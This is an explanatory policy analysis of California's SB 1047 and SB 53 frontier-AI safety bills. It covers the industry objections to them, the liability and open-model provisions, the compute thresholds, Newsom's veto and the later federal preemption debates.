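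The complaint was strongest about the word "reasonable". Under the text of 16 April, a developer needed "reasonable assurance", a "reasonable margin for safety" and "reasonable safeguards", and could not release a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained. The Judiciary staff pointed out that courts regularly judge what is reasonable in negligence cases, but also thought the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret them. A court judging a carmaker can draw on decades of crashes, but a court applying the bill would have had much less to draw on, because nobody had yet caused a catastrophe with a frontier model. The bill also put no number on "mass casualties".

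The opponents seem not to have noticed how harsh one provision was. A developer could not rely on an exemption if it had overlooked a "reasonably foreseeable" weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if any other developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The text did not require that other developer to have told anyone, so a company could have been at fault for missing a weakness that a competitor had kept secret.

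The Chamber also warned of criminal liability, because developers had to certify their conclusions under penalty of perjury when the necessary certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". This was overstated, since the bill asked developers to "reasonably exclude" a danger, which is less than certainty. Perjury in California also requires knowingly making a false statement, so an executive's honest mistake would not have qualified. Wiener removed the perjury provisions in August anyway and relied on civil penalties.

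The Chamber repeated its catch-22 argument to the Assembly, where the privacy committee's staff agreed that it was confusing to assess a model that did not yet exist. Their solution was to abolish the exemption, which made the bill stricter because every developer of a covered model would then have to assess its risks and take precautions.

### Harm done by other people

Golombek said the bill made developers liable for failing to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses of a model", even when someone had jailbroken it by getting round its safeguards. The Chamber wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable.

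The April text required only "reasonable safeguards" against the bill's catastrophic harms, and it barred release only if an "unreasonable risk" of them remained. These duties did not cover ordinary fraud or small hacks, and they did not require safeguards that nobody could defeat. The bill also left all other laws in force, so it did not shield a person who misused a model.

Golombek was still right that a jailbreak would not automatically have excused the developer. The bill's definition of a "posttraining modification" included removing a model's safeguards, and developers had to allow for such modifications in their tests. If an amateur could strip out the safeguards in an afternoon, the Attorney General could have argued that they had never been reasonable. That seems fair, because only the developer can strengthen them before release. The case is harder if an expert attacker uses a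 method nobody knew about at the time. The April text gave the developer no explicit defence in that situation, and a court would have had to decide what "reasonable" required.

The Assembly staff, by contrast, were concerned that one provision was too weak. The April version required developers to "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which the staff thought arguably meant only that they had to try. The June amendments replaced this with a plain prohibition.

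In August Wiener moved the bill closer to ordinary negligence law by replacing "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care". He also limited the large civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Chamber had called the penalties excessive. Under the April text, a developer could have owed 10 per cent of a model's development cost before anyone had been hurt.

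### Open models and small companies

The developer of an open model publishes its weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The Chamber argued that the bill would discourage this because developers would have to be able to shut their models down and, to report safety incidents, would have to monitor everything other people did with them.

The worry about shutdowns came partly from loose drafting. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying that this person was the developer. Wiener most likely meant only the developer's own copies. The June amendments made that explicit, and Assembly staff assured open-source developers that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

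The duties on derivative models were a more serious problem. The developer's safeguards had to cover derivatives too, and the developer had to "provide reasonable requirements" to those who built them. But a company that has published a model's weights can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers, and other people can often train the safeguards away at little cost. Under the April text, the original developer also stayed responsible however much someone else retrained the model, because only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition of a derivative.

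This would probably have ruled out open release of a model with a hazardous capability until someone invented safeguards that survive retraining. Supporters could fairly answer that nobody should publish such a model. But a developer unsure whether its model was dangerous would also have had good reason to keep it closed, so researchers and startups would have lost access to some harmless models.

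By June the bill treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as the developer of a new model. Below that limit, the original developer remained responsible. The Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through retraining up to that limit. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less data. The staff's amendments let the state adjust the limit from 2027. Wiener later added a $10 million cost threshold, which protected small companies that fine-tune other people's models but did not solve the original developer's problem.

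Golombek stressed that many of the members who had contacted the Chamber about the bill were small businesses. Hardly any of them could have afforded to train a covered model. The coalition's letter claimed that the bill also covered "any fine-tuning by downstream customers and users", but the April text's definition of a developer excluded end users, as well as application developers using other companies' models. Many small companies build their products on open models, however, so the bill could have hurt them indirectly if it had led large companies to stop releasing those models.

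### The computing threshold

The coalition predicted that the threshold of 10^26 operations would "become obsolete within a year". It also objected to treating a model's size as a measure of its danger. It argued that the bill missed small models built for malicious purposes and imposed large costs on responsible developers of powerful ones.

As a forecast about the law, this was wrong, because SB 53 used the same figure seventeen months later. The objection about size has held up better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. Applying the usual rule of thumb to DeepSeek's published figures gives an estimate of about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model underlying R1, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

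The April text partly addressed the coalition's complaint that the bill overlooked small models, because it included an alternative test based on performance. That test was gone by mid-June, and the bill then covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost condition reassured startups but left the bill more open to the complaint about small models. The Assembly's amendments would have let the Frontier Model Division change the operations threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost condition.

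### The veto

Newsom took up two of the industry's arguments in his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The Chamber had likewise complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications.

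Governor Newsom did not accept that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence. He then asked a group of experts to recommend how to regulate frontier models, and they reported in June 2025.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The Governmental Organization Committee voted 13–0 for SB 53 on 25 March 2025, before the bill had any safety rules for developers, so the vote is weak evidence of whether the committee would have supported them. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that Niello, who had not voted on SB 1047 in the Judiciary Committee, voted for SB 53 in that committee two weeks later, also before Wiener added the safety rules.

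Wiener then used the experts' report to turn SB 53 into a law mainly about disclosure:

| | SB 1047, text of 16 April 2024 | SB 53, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | Irrelevant | Main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Had to give reasonable assurance against catastrophic harm | Developer decides the content, publishes it and must follow it |
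| Release of a risky model | Not allowed if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed, with a published report |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Shutdown capability, checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 per cent of development cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

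SB 53 largely gave the industry what it wanted on liability. A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a document or report an incident, for making a false or misleading statement, or for breaking its own safety plan, but not merely because someone jailbreaks its model and causes a disaster. The law prescribes no particular safety standard, so a company could comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. For a model that cost $100 million to develop, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

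SB 53 was also more precise, defining a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it required developers to report fewer incidents. SB 1047 would have required them to report the theft of any non-exempt covered model's weights, while SB 53 requires this only if the theft results in death or injury.

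Newsom's objection about size applied to SB 53 at least as much as to SB 1047. The Chamber, TechNet and another industry association made this point in a joint letter, which asked the legislature to regulate according to a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue and cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size. The associations' request was consistent with the coalition's 2024 argument about size, but it was hard to reconcile with Golombek's concern for small businesses because it would have brought more small companies under the law.

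SB 53 did not distinguish between high-risk and low-risk uses either. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Newsom signed the bill even though it met neither of these objections from his veto message. This suggests that he had cared more about how much SB 1047 required of developers than about which models it covered. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it supported SB 53, favoring its disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

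### Federal standards

Golombek's last argument was that the federal government was already acting. He asked the states to let NIST's AI Safety Institute finish its work before considering their own rules. This was a reasonable request in April 2024, because the institute was only a few months old and Biden's executive order had told federal agencies to develop tests and guidelines for large models. The coalition also feared that developers would face two conflicting sets of standards.

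SB 1047 partly accounted for federal work by counting NIST's guidance among the rules developers had to follow. SB 53 deals with the overlap more directly by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules if the federal version is at least as strict.

Waiting for the AI Safety Institute would not have given California an enforceable standard, because the institute could not compel companies to do anything. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing.

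The first big fight in Congress was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*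 (2026) reports that the override covered laws related to AI development, which would probably include SB 53.

U.S. Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The industry could therefore end up with a federal law more intrusive than the state bill it had opposed.

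Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive that change, though they think the new Congress could bring a federal standard.
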